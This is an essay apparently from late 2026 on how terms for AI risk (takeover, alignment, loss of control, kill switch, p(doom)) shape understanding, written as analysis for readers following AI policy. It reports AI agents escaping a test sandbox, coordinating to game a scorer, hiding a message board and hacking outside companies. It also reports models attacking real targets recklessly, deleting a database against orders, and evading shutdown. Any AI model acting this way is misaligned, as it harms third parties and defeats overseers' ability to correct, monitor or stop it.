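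Bostrom's book already contained an "AI takeover scenario", and in 2022 the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra used the word in the title of a long essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that if companies reward models for whatever pleases human reviewers, a capable enough model will learn to deceive the reviewers when deception earns more reward, and may eventually do best by seizing control. Holden Karnofsky was blunter in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published the same year. By "defeat" he meant that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone, and he thought they could do this through sheer numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people.

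"AI takeover" usually means that AI systems themselves seize control, though people using AI can also carry out a takeover. The term suggests force and a fairly sudden event. It leaves out how the systems came to be in a position to seize control, which would normally involve many human decisions.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues used Carlsmith's term "disempowerment" for a different scenario. They argued that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. This could take many years, and it requires neither force nor an AI system that seeks power. The term "gradual disempowerment" therefore doesn't identify anyone to blame. This second usage also makes the sentence "AI could disempower humanity"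 ambiguous, because one reader may imagine machines grabbing power and another ordinary firms cutting costs.

The 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues is about "AI-enabled coups", in which a few people seize power with AI systems that obey them. Davidson and his colleagues worried about obedient AI workforces, secretly loyal systems, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Such a coup is as sudden as an ordinary military coup and also relies on force or the threat of it. The term leaves out the possibility that the AI systems will not stay loyal to the new ruler.

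### One event in five vocabularies

Suppose an AI company gradually hands its research, security and finances to its own AI systems, and an elected government uses the same systems to run its army. Managers and generals come to approve whatever the systems recommend. Later, the government orders the systems to change course, but they refuse and nobody can override them.

| Vocabulary | How a speaker would describe the event | Who looks responsible | Which remedy seems natural |
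|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | One project has got so far ahead that nobody can oppose it. | The leading project, and rivals who fell behind | Slow the leader down, or make sure someone trustworthy leads |
| Disempowerment (Carlsmith) | Power-seeking AI systems have left people without power. | Developers who released systems they did not understand | Solve alignment before releasing such systems |
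| Takeover | AI systems have seized the company and the army. | The AI systems | Better containment and reliable ways to shut systems down |
| Gradual disempowerment | People gave up one decision after another until their wishes stopped mattering. | Nobody in particular | Laws that reserve important decisions for people |
| AI-enabled coup | The chief executive has used AI to seize the state. | The chief executive | Limits on who can command the systems, and checks for hidden loyalties |

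The first four descriptions could all be true at once. The last depends on whether the chief executive told the systems to refuse, a detail missing from the story. People who call the event a takeover may never think to ask about it. If they call it a coup instead, they may arrest the chief executive but leave the systems running.

If the danger is that the wrong project is ahead, as in the first row, an obvious response is to help the right one go faster, which would make some of the other dangers worse. "Gradual disempowerment" has a different weakness. It spreads blame so widely that a general who stopped reading his orders seems no more at fault than someone who bought a chatbot subscription.

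### Why some writers chose the drier words

The word "disempowerment" helped Carlsmith's argument, which treats the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity as one step and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe as another. A critic can accept the first and dispute the second. That is harder with "takeover", and harder still with "defeat", because both words already sound like disasters. Kulveit and colleagues had a more basic reason to choose "disempowerment", since nobody takes over in the scenario they describe.

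These are ordinary reasons for choosing a technical term, and neither is about sparing anyone's feelings. But outsiders may still hear a euphemism. An employee with a rude manager can feel "disempowered", and the word alone doesn't suggest that Carlsmith's version includes cases in which everyone dies. "Takeover" is plainer, though it also has a milder everyday meaning, gaining control of a company.

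Cotra was still using the term "takeover" in 2026. That July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Cotra helped investigate the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI models known about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

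A reader asked what the mechanism would be, and listed possibilities that included superhuman nanotechnology, a "sudden robot coup", a released biological agent and nuclear weapons. Most of these seemed out of reach within the next six months. Another reader explained that Cotra's six-month estimate was for a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) keep a hidden operation running inside the company that built them. She expected agents to be capable of that in about six months, but seizing "hard power" would take longer. The hidden group could do so only after newer models had joined it, the company had handed over more of its work, and governments and armies had come to depend on systems the group controlled.

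Cotra added this detailed explanation after the plain word led readers to ask the right question. The candour claim's defenders say plain wording prevents this kind of exchange. But the word had also misled people. Most of the path she described looks more like gradual disempowerment than a robot coup, with force coming at the end if at all. "50% of the way" also sounds like a measurement, although nobody has a scale for it.

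### The objection about motives

Saying that AI systems take over, or "go rogue", treats them as if they had aims of their own. Some critics think this is a mistake with bad consequences. The argument intensified after 29 August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the Hugging Face incident in "plain English". Hurley (2026) recounts in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Patel called groups of cooperating agents "civilizations" and wrote about what they felt and wanted.

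Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth argued that agents do not experience time, feel excitement or die, and that crediting them with such things distracts from OpenAI's lax testing arrangements, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages people to demand rights for software.

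Others concentrated on responsibility. Higgins (2026) argued in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI "off the hook". He was writing about later cases in which OpenAI's agents had got into outside databases, including government ones, and he thought nobody had forbidden them to. The word already had this use in banking, where a bank that calls an employee a "rogue trader" implies that the management knew nothing.

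The Associated Press (AP) took the critics' side in September, when it warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reported an angry response from AI enthusiasts. Anika Collier Navaroli supported the AP in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, with a story about a young relative who had worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She wrote that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, since the child was simply good at spotting patterns and had "a ton of motivation". The comparison weakens her case, because motivation is what the critics say AI systems lack.

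Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". In a post that Hurley reproduces, he argued that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and more stupid than they are.

The incident supports him on this point. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, studied the agents' records together. The agents' task was to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they took only about four hours to find a way to get the answers without doing the work. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they thought the automatic scorer would otherwise reject it. They were wrong about the scorer, and OpenAI's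 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the effort did not improve their scores.

This is hard to explain without mentioning a goal and a mistaken expectation. Seth compared agents to water finding its way down a slope, but these agents investigated how they would be scored, which water does not do. We can say they were trying to fool a scorer without supposing that they felt anything, much as we can say a chess program is trying to win a queen. "Takeover" implies only trying in this sense. Seth seems to be right about "giddy with excitement", though, because that phrase also implies feeling.

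The reply does not remove the worry about responsibility, but that worry applies to some words more than others, since a newspaper can report that a tiger attacked a visitor without excusing the zoo. The two vocabularies also do not divide neatly between companies and their critics. Hurley found that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing". At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman insisted that the technology is a tool, while a researcher known as Roon recommended picturing "guys living in computers". Company staff would probably agree more if human-like language were mainly a way for companies to avoid blame.

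### "Security incident" or "rogue AI"

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline omits that one partner's AI had broken into the other's systems. OpenAI (2026) was franker in the text below, writing that its models had got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, using stolen credentials among other methods. It called the episode "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test.

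The word "rogue" does not appear in that announcement, but journalists attributed it to the company. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) uses the word alongside a statement in which Altman spoke only of "a significant security incident". *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), published two days after the announcement, compares the event to science fiction. It was an AP article, and two months later the AP warned other journalists about this sort of language. Forlini (2026) wrote in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that the models "broke out" and "autonomously decided to hack another company".

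"Broke out" was accurate, because OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and they got past the barriers. Anthropic, a competitor with no need to exaggerate, also wrote that the models had "broken out".

"Rogue" is harder to judge because it has two senses. It was right in the sense that the agents did harmful things nobody had authorised, and OpenAI came close to conceding this in August when it wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The word can also mean that the agents had abandoned the purpose their makers gave them, which was mostly wrong, although some did set their own tasks aside to help the group. Greenblatt reports that agents joined the attack most often to learn how to trick the test's scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

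The phrase "broke free from human control" went too far. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, after an alert drew its attention to them, and Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems. The failure was that the agents had escaped notice for a long time. An OpenAI team had seen one of them using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp the significance of this. OpenAI calculates that its best monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The word "rogue" obscures these human lapses. *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (Cress, 2026) quotes a better description from an interview with Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who said that OpenAI "didn't make a secure enough sandbox",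 meaning an isolated test environment.

Neither vocabulary conveyed the most surprising facts. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been helping one another to cheat, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Cotra, an expert who was about to investigate the incident, had read OpenAI's first post and assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and that they wanted Hugging Face's answer keys, as the post implied. She had, in her words, "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary and may not have known better. A reader who had seen only the word "rogue" would have been no better informed than Cotra.

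By late August OpenAI's language had changed. It called the agents' actions "misaligned", acknowledged the possibility of "loss-of-control incidents" and described the episode as a "warning shot". Nate Soares of MIRI had used "warning shot" in the AP's story five weeks earlier to argue against making the models any smarter. OpenAI used the phrase to argue for stronger safeguards, with slower progress "when needed".

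In the Anthropic incidents, by contrast, the press was less accurate at first and the company later had to correct itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its Claude models "gained unauthorized access" to the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

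Claude therefore had nothing to break out of. Yet Muncaster (2026) was headlined *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, and *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) attributed to Anthropic the statement that the models "managed to escape". Anthropic had written that Claude made no deliberate attempt to escape. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), was plain, short and correct.

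However, Anthropic did more than deny an escape. It also judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Seth objects to this kind of mental language, which here made the model look better, because a machine that attacks a real company by mistake sounds much less alarming than one that doesn't care.

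Anthropic later took back much of this. In a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, it regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. Its researchers had edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real, then rerun one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the behaviour as showing "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that another model stopped by itself on realising that its target was real, but in most reruns that model kept attacking.

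"Operational failure" was the most technical phrase either company used but also the least accurate, because it described the open connection and not what the models did with it. "Rogue" is still a poor description, because the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise Anthropic had set them, did not coordinate with one another and did not try to hide what they had done. "Reckless" is better than either, because outsiders understand it, it does not imply a rebellion, and it leaves room to ask who gave a reckless system an internet connection.

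## "Control", "alignment" and "loss of control"

Insiders chose "alignment" over "control" in 2014. They had given "alignment" at least three meanings by the time Anthropic blamed its Claude incidents on an operational failure more than an "alignment failure". "Control" has come back into use and is now the usual word in laws and official reports.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2001 MIRI called its subject "Friendly AI", which it defined as the study of how to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Rob Bensinger, who has written a short history of the term, explains that MIRI deliberately set an ambitious goal because researchers would have been tempted to forget about the long run under a narrower definition, and MIRI doubted that anyone else was thinking about it.

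By 2014 the field was growing, and both MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a new name for the problem. According to Bensinger, both disliked Bostrom's name, "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began using it in public. This account comes from the same history that did not quite match Soares's recollection.

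"Alignment" sounds more like engineering than "Friendly AI" did, which probably made the subject easier to raise with other computer scientists. The new name was not much of a euphemism, since "Friendly AI" was hardly frightening and neither name refers to what happens if the work fails.

But the change of name from "Friendly AI" to "alignment" preserved an old misunderstanding. Russell had taken "Friendly AI" to mean giving AI systems good goals that defer to people, while MIRI had meant getting good behaviour by any method, including limiting what a system can do or isolating it from the outside world. Each side kept its own meaning when it adopted "alignment", and they only gradually discovered the difference.

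MIRI also changed what it meant by "aligned". In its December 2014 research agenda, it called a system aligned with human interests if the system reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016, it used "aligned" as short for "aligned with the interests of the operators". Bensinger explains that MIRI had come to think AI was advancing too fast for anyone to work out first what would be good for humanity, and now wanted an AI that people could aim at a pivotal act. MIRI's test problem was to have an AI make two strawberries identical down to their cells, without doing anything strange or disruptive.

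In less than two years, "the operators" replaced "human interests", a large change that someone who heard only the word "aligned" would have missed.

Bensinger now distinguishes three projects that share the name:

- Intent alignment, a term associated with Paul Christiano, means getting an AI to try to do what it thinks its user wants.
- "Strawberry" alignment means getting an AI to carry out a few very difficult tasks safely and reliably.
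- The most ambitious kind means getting an AI to work out how to make the whole future good, by inferring what everyone would want and combining their wishes fairly.

Success at one kind of alignment doesn't guarantee success at another. An AI that sincerely tries to please its user might still fail at a task such as copying a strawberry perfectly, and one that succeeds at that task might have no idea what people want from life.

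Suppose two directors of an AI company, Anna and Ben, agree that a new system is "aligned" and vote to sell it to foreign governments. Anna means that the system tries to do what its user wants, while Ben means that using it will turn out well for humanity. In thousands of tests, the system has always tried to do what its user wanted, which is good evidence for Anna's claim but almost none for Ben's. A year later, a president asks the system for a plan to cancel an election and jail the opposition, and it produces an effective one. Anna is appalled by the president but thinks the system worked as intended, while Ben concludes that it was never aligned. They would probably have noticed before the vote that they meant different things if someone had asked either of them what the system was aligned with.

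Bensinger saw some merit in Anna's usage because it makes clear that the skill needed for a pivotal act could also serve bad ends. But he thought Yudkowsky would object that it would lead idealistic newcomers to conclude that the field exists to make AI useful to powerful people. He proposed admitting that the word is ambiguous and looking for better names for the second and third projects.

### How "alignment" became comfortable

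A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum preferred "alignment" to "safety" but expected to need another term soon, because "alignment" was losing its meaning. A reader replied that it already had. People had presented InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as alignment work, but the reader could not see how it reduced existential risk.

This is almost the reverse of Pinker's euphemism treadmill, in which polite words acquire negative associations. "Alignment" began as a name for preventing a catastrophe, and lost that association as people applied it to making chatbots more helpful. No one had to intend this change. Researchers who work on helpfulness have a fair claim to the word in Anna's sense, and they greatly outnumber the people who think about preventing catastrophe.

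The forum writer complained that people take "safety" to mean building a harmless but useless AI. Following Yudkowsky, the writer counted a powerful AI as "safe" if releasing it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The reasoning is that anyone who got the odds that low, for a system able to end the danger from other AI, would have solved most of the problem and could easily lower them much further. That may be true, but an outsider who heard an insider call a system "safe" would be horrified to learn the definition.

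The writer wanted a name that covered the whole goal of excellent long-run outcomes. The same reader thought this would be worse, because "good outcomes" is so vague that most AI researchers will take it to mean whatever they already work on. "Safety" at least starts from the idea of AI systems causing unintended harm, and extinction is an extreme case of that. The reader seems right. People misread all the proposed names, so it makes sense to prefer one whose misreadings still involve something going wrong.

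### "Loss of control" becomes official

In 2019 Russell returned to the word he had disliked, using "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his book *Human Compatible*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the book as an argument for aligning machines' objectives with human values, so he had not abandoned alignment. "Control" may be better for a book cover because it needs no explanation. Some researchers use "AI control" for work on limiting the harm that AI systems can do even if they are misaligned.

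Governments chose the phrase "loss of control", which regulators can put on an agenda without embarrassment. The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report (February 2026) traces the worry about losing control of AI to Alan Turing and other founders of computing, but the phrase is newer in this sense. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works on the dangers of future AI and found that most did not use it. Officials in other fields did use it, for skidding cars, aircraft that leave their flight path, missing radioactive material and leaked personal data.

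"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. The International AI Safety Report now defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very costly would count. The new wording includes them. Singapore AISI kept the older criterion in the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

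The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, sets a much lower bar for loss of control. It covers the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue that people already lose control in this sense, for instance when an AI cheats on a test its user wanted it to take honestly. They also cite a coding system that wiped a company's live database after someone had told it not to change anything. Neither case comes close to meeting the international report's definition, because the owners could turn the system off.

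According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI have to identify, respond to and report. How broadly the phrase is read could therefore affect what companies must disclose.

In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a definition of "loss of control" that covers, among many other things, an AI that behaves contrary to its instructions. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* of 2026 has its own definition. The Hugging Face attack shows how much these definitions differ.

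| Text | What "loss of control" means | Does the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, because OpenAI could shut the agents down |
| Singapore Consensus | AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it | No, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, because OpenAI had failed to direct the agents reliably |
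| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI disobeys instructions, breaks rules or subverts oversight, among other things | Yes |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing | Arguable, because the attack began in a test |

A European official could therefore say that companies lose control of AI every week, and an adviser relying on the international report could say it has never happened. Both would be right, but a minister listening to them might think they disagreed about the facts.

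The definitions also differ on how control is lost. The Singapore Consensus includes "passively ceding control", which covers gradual disempowerment. The International AI Safety Report sets that aside in a footnote and concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine control. Its definition requires AI to be outside *anyone's* control, so a dictator whose AI systems obey him perfectly would not count as a case of loss of control.

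Chin and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, because people who write at length about losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly reachable goals and then reliably reach them. On this view, control over AI is only a means to the things people care about, and it may not be enough, just as a great harvest won't feed a farmer who can't cook. People could also lose control of their food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI gained control of anything. Using this definition also means specifying who is in control and of what, which would have helped with the dictator example. Its drawback is that it is too broad for "loss of control" to pick out a new danger, since Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time.

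The international report explains to policymakers within half a page how severe the consequences of "loss of control" could be. Its first paragraph on the subject states that some experts take seriously the possibility of "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", and the next adds that others find such scenarios implausible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential cases, which call for a different kind of emergency planning.

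Stix and colleagues wanted a scale of loss of control (LoC) that officials could use, and they chose much blander terms. "Deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain, while "Bounded LoC" causes great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict LoC", at the top of the scale, covers the most severe and permanent cases, such as human extinction. They found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to place on the scale. Four of these ended in human extinction, which they priced at about $550 trillion.

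Stix and colleagues define each term clearly, so nobody who reads the paper could be misled. But people also use the abbreviations without the definitions, and a reader who sees "Strict LoC" in a briefing note can't tell that it means everyone is dead. Estimating harm in dollars has a similar effect. It also weakens the scale, because severity and persistence are supposed to be separate measures, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. A brief disaster that costs a trillion dollars therefore ranks the same as an equally costly slow one that nobody can stop.

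### "Kill switch"

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the US House of Representatives. "Kill switch" is an ordinary term for a control that stops a machine in an emergency, but the bill uses it only in the short title. The text refers to a "shutdown capability" and a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", under which officials could have an AI slowed down or restricted before having it shut down. The long title is even drier and concerns "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology".

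Lieu and Moran used the plain words to win support. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu warning that powerful AI systems "can go rogue" and an ally asking for "a reliable off switch". Another supporter hardly mentions danger and compares the bill to brakes, which let cars go fast. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed way to shut down such AI systems. The bill has sponsors from both parties, although the candour claim suggests that plain wording makes a proposal too alarming to discuss. But switching off a dangerous machine is easy to name plainly, so the bill is a poor test of whether people could discuss melting the world's GPUs in the same way.

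The legal definition of "loss of control" matters more than the name, and it covers less than the name suggests. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that a "loss-of-control scenario" was a risky action the developer had not intended, but the bill's text refers to an unintended *goal*. Anthropic's Claude models attacked real companies while pursuing the exercise they had been set, so those attacks might not meet the definition.

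The text also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents began in tests, so a company's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applies. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The posted draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so Lieu probably did not have that attack in mind when he settled the wording.

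If officials found that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. These powers apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology.

"Kill switch" also suggests that there is one switch and that it works. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that an AI which expects to be shut down may copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and that models have already tried all three. An order to a company does little about copies on other people's computers. The sponsors' simple name for the remedy makes it easy to understand, but also makes it sound more dependable than it is. Lieu pressed for a vote before the end of the year when he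 spoke to CNBC on 6 August (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Plain language from Beijing

In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had been preparing for some of the same dangers. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is an everyday one. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) applied it to the Hugging Face attack in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), written for the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong blamed the United States, arguing that the attack showed what happens when it leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. The international report's definition would have ruled out that argument, since OpenAI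 regained control.

The journal went further in November, when it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the problems of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

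Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view and gives some reasons for caution. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and the essay does not call for slowing AI down. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress, so to them the sentence is less about machines rapidly improving themselves.

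Party writers have a lot to lose by choosing the wrong words, so under the candour claim we would expect milder wording from them. The blunt sentence may have been safe to write because describing an outcome plainly does not commit anyone to a plan for preventing it. It comes at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the essay then calls for international cooperation and criticises export controls.

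### "Meaningful human control"

Arms control offers an older example of "control" in diplomacy. For more than a decade, campaigners and diplomats have discussed weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, often in terms of "meaningful human control". A government can endorse the phrase without deciding how much control is meaningful. One government may think a person must approve every strike, while another may think it enough for an officer to choose an area and a type of target hours before the weapon selects and attacks targets itself. The phrase's vagueness allowed governments with incompatible positions to discuss the weapons.

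It has not led them to agree on rules. Qing Yuan writes that countries still draw very different ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, that existing international law fits such weapons badly, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when their use results in a war crime. The essay adds that a shared willingness to govern AI does not automatically produce specific rules that apply to everyone. Qing Yuan blames differences in values and rivalry between the great powers, not the wording. That seems fair, because governments that want different weapons would have disagreed over a precise phrase too, and probably sooner, although a precise phrase would have made clear what they disagreed about.

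The latest agreement is even vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Being "involved" is a weaker requirement than having "control". A general who approves whatever his AI recommends is involved in every decision, even if he has no power to refuse.

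## "Doom", "p(doom)" and "doomer"

"Doom" is as vague as "control" but unsuited to diplomatic statements. AI safety researchers first used it among themselves, half-jokingly, for anything that might go permanently wrong. Interviewers now ask executives for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to doom, and "doomer" has become an insult.

### From forum comment to interview question

"P(doom)" uses the notation of probability theory, where P(rain) is the probability of rain. The earliest known use seems to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009.

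People in the field were putting numbers on the danger long before the public heard of "p(doom)". In an online argument with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping everyone out at "easily larger than 10%". A rough figure was enough because he was using it to decide what to work on. He said that if somebody could show the odds were under 1%, he would switch to another neglected danger, such as nanotechnology.

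Forum users also pointed out that the people giving estimates of p(doom) might be biased. One LessWrong commenter accepted that "DOOM-based organisations" might help save the world, but thought their "obvious vested interests" made them bad sources on "the actual value of p(DOOM)".

The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers. Interviewers then asked company heads for their estimates. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have given no figure beyond "more than zero", though Altman called the risk big enough to take seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a figure in September 2025 but left the outcome vague, saying there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly".

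It is also odd to ask a chief executive for such a forecast. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that making a forecast "can mask the fact that you have power". Chief executives who give one are partly saying how they intend to run their companies, just as a driver who puts his chance of crashing at 25% is partly telling his passengers how he intends to drive.

### One set of beliefs, many numbers

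King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who want to reduce the risk to drop the term, chiefly because nobody can tell what it refers to. It might mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future.

A LessWrong post, *Taboo P(doom)*, criticizes the term for also lumping extinction together with disempowerment, though the two may take different measures to prevent. A reader of that post pointed out that "the probability that we're doomed" can mean either the chance that a catastrophe will happen or the chance that it is already too late to prevent one. A reader of King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the number leaves out what people do about the risk, as if it were fixed.

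Suppose Maria and Tom agree about everything. They think there is a 50% chance that governments will regulate AI effectively. If governments do, AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction, a 6% chance of permanently disempowering people without killing them all, and a 2% chance of causing a collapse from which civilisation eventually recovers. If governments don't, the chances are 20%, 30% and 10%.

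| What counts as "doom" | If governments act | If nobody acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 8% | 50% | 29% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or collapse | 10% | 60% | 35% |

Maria uses "doom" to mean only extinction and allows for the chance that governments act, so her p(doom) is 11%. Tom counts all three outcomes and takes the question to be about what happens if nobody acts, so his is 60%. They would make the same bets on any clearly specified event, but a journalist would report that they disagree widely.

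Paul Christiano has given several such numbers himself. In 2023 he estimated about a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance each of extinction and AI takeover, which partly overlap. *The Independent* used the largest number in its headline, reporting a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'".

Time limits also get lost. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times published *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a headline with a similar figure but a much earlier deadline. If the headline was based on Hubinger's estimate, it more than doubled the annual risk.

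Some writers avoid the trouble by defining their terms. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) said before discussing the odds that he would use "x-risk" only for extinction caused by AI. Others add a qualifier that makes the meaning less clear. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase of the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked what could be similarly bad. Insiders would probably answer that a permanent tyranny could be, but the question is fair because someone who hears the phrase has no way of knowing that.

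The case for using numbers is that words are vague too. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that one "optimist" may put the risk below 1% and another below 20%, a large disagreement that the word hides. Numbers also let people compare projects. Gowers reports the reasoning behind a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, which is that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average.

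That calculation needs a probability of extinction, though, not a probability of "doom". King advised specifying the event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else. Specifying the event keeps the advantages of a number and adds only a few words. Even Yudkowsky has advised against using the term, according to the title of a LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. One of the post's readers thought it reasonable for people who won't examine the arguments themselves to go by the rough consensus of those they trust. Those people would still need to know which event the consensus was about.

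King also thought the number had become a sign of group membership. He recalled a joke on Twitter that anyone whose p(doom) was too low could now lose access to "the EA cuddle pile" (EA stands for effective altruism).

### What the experts disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigated the beliefs behind these numbers. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of those who replied, about two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

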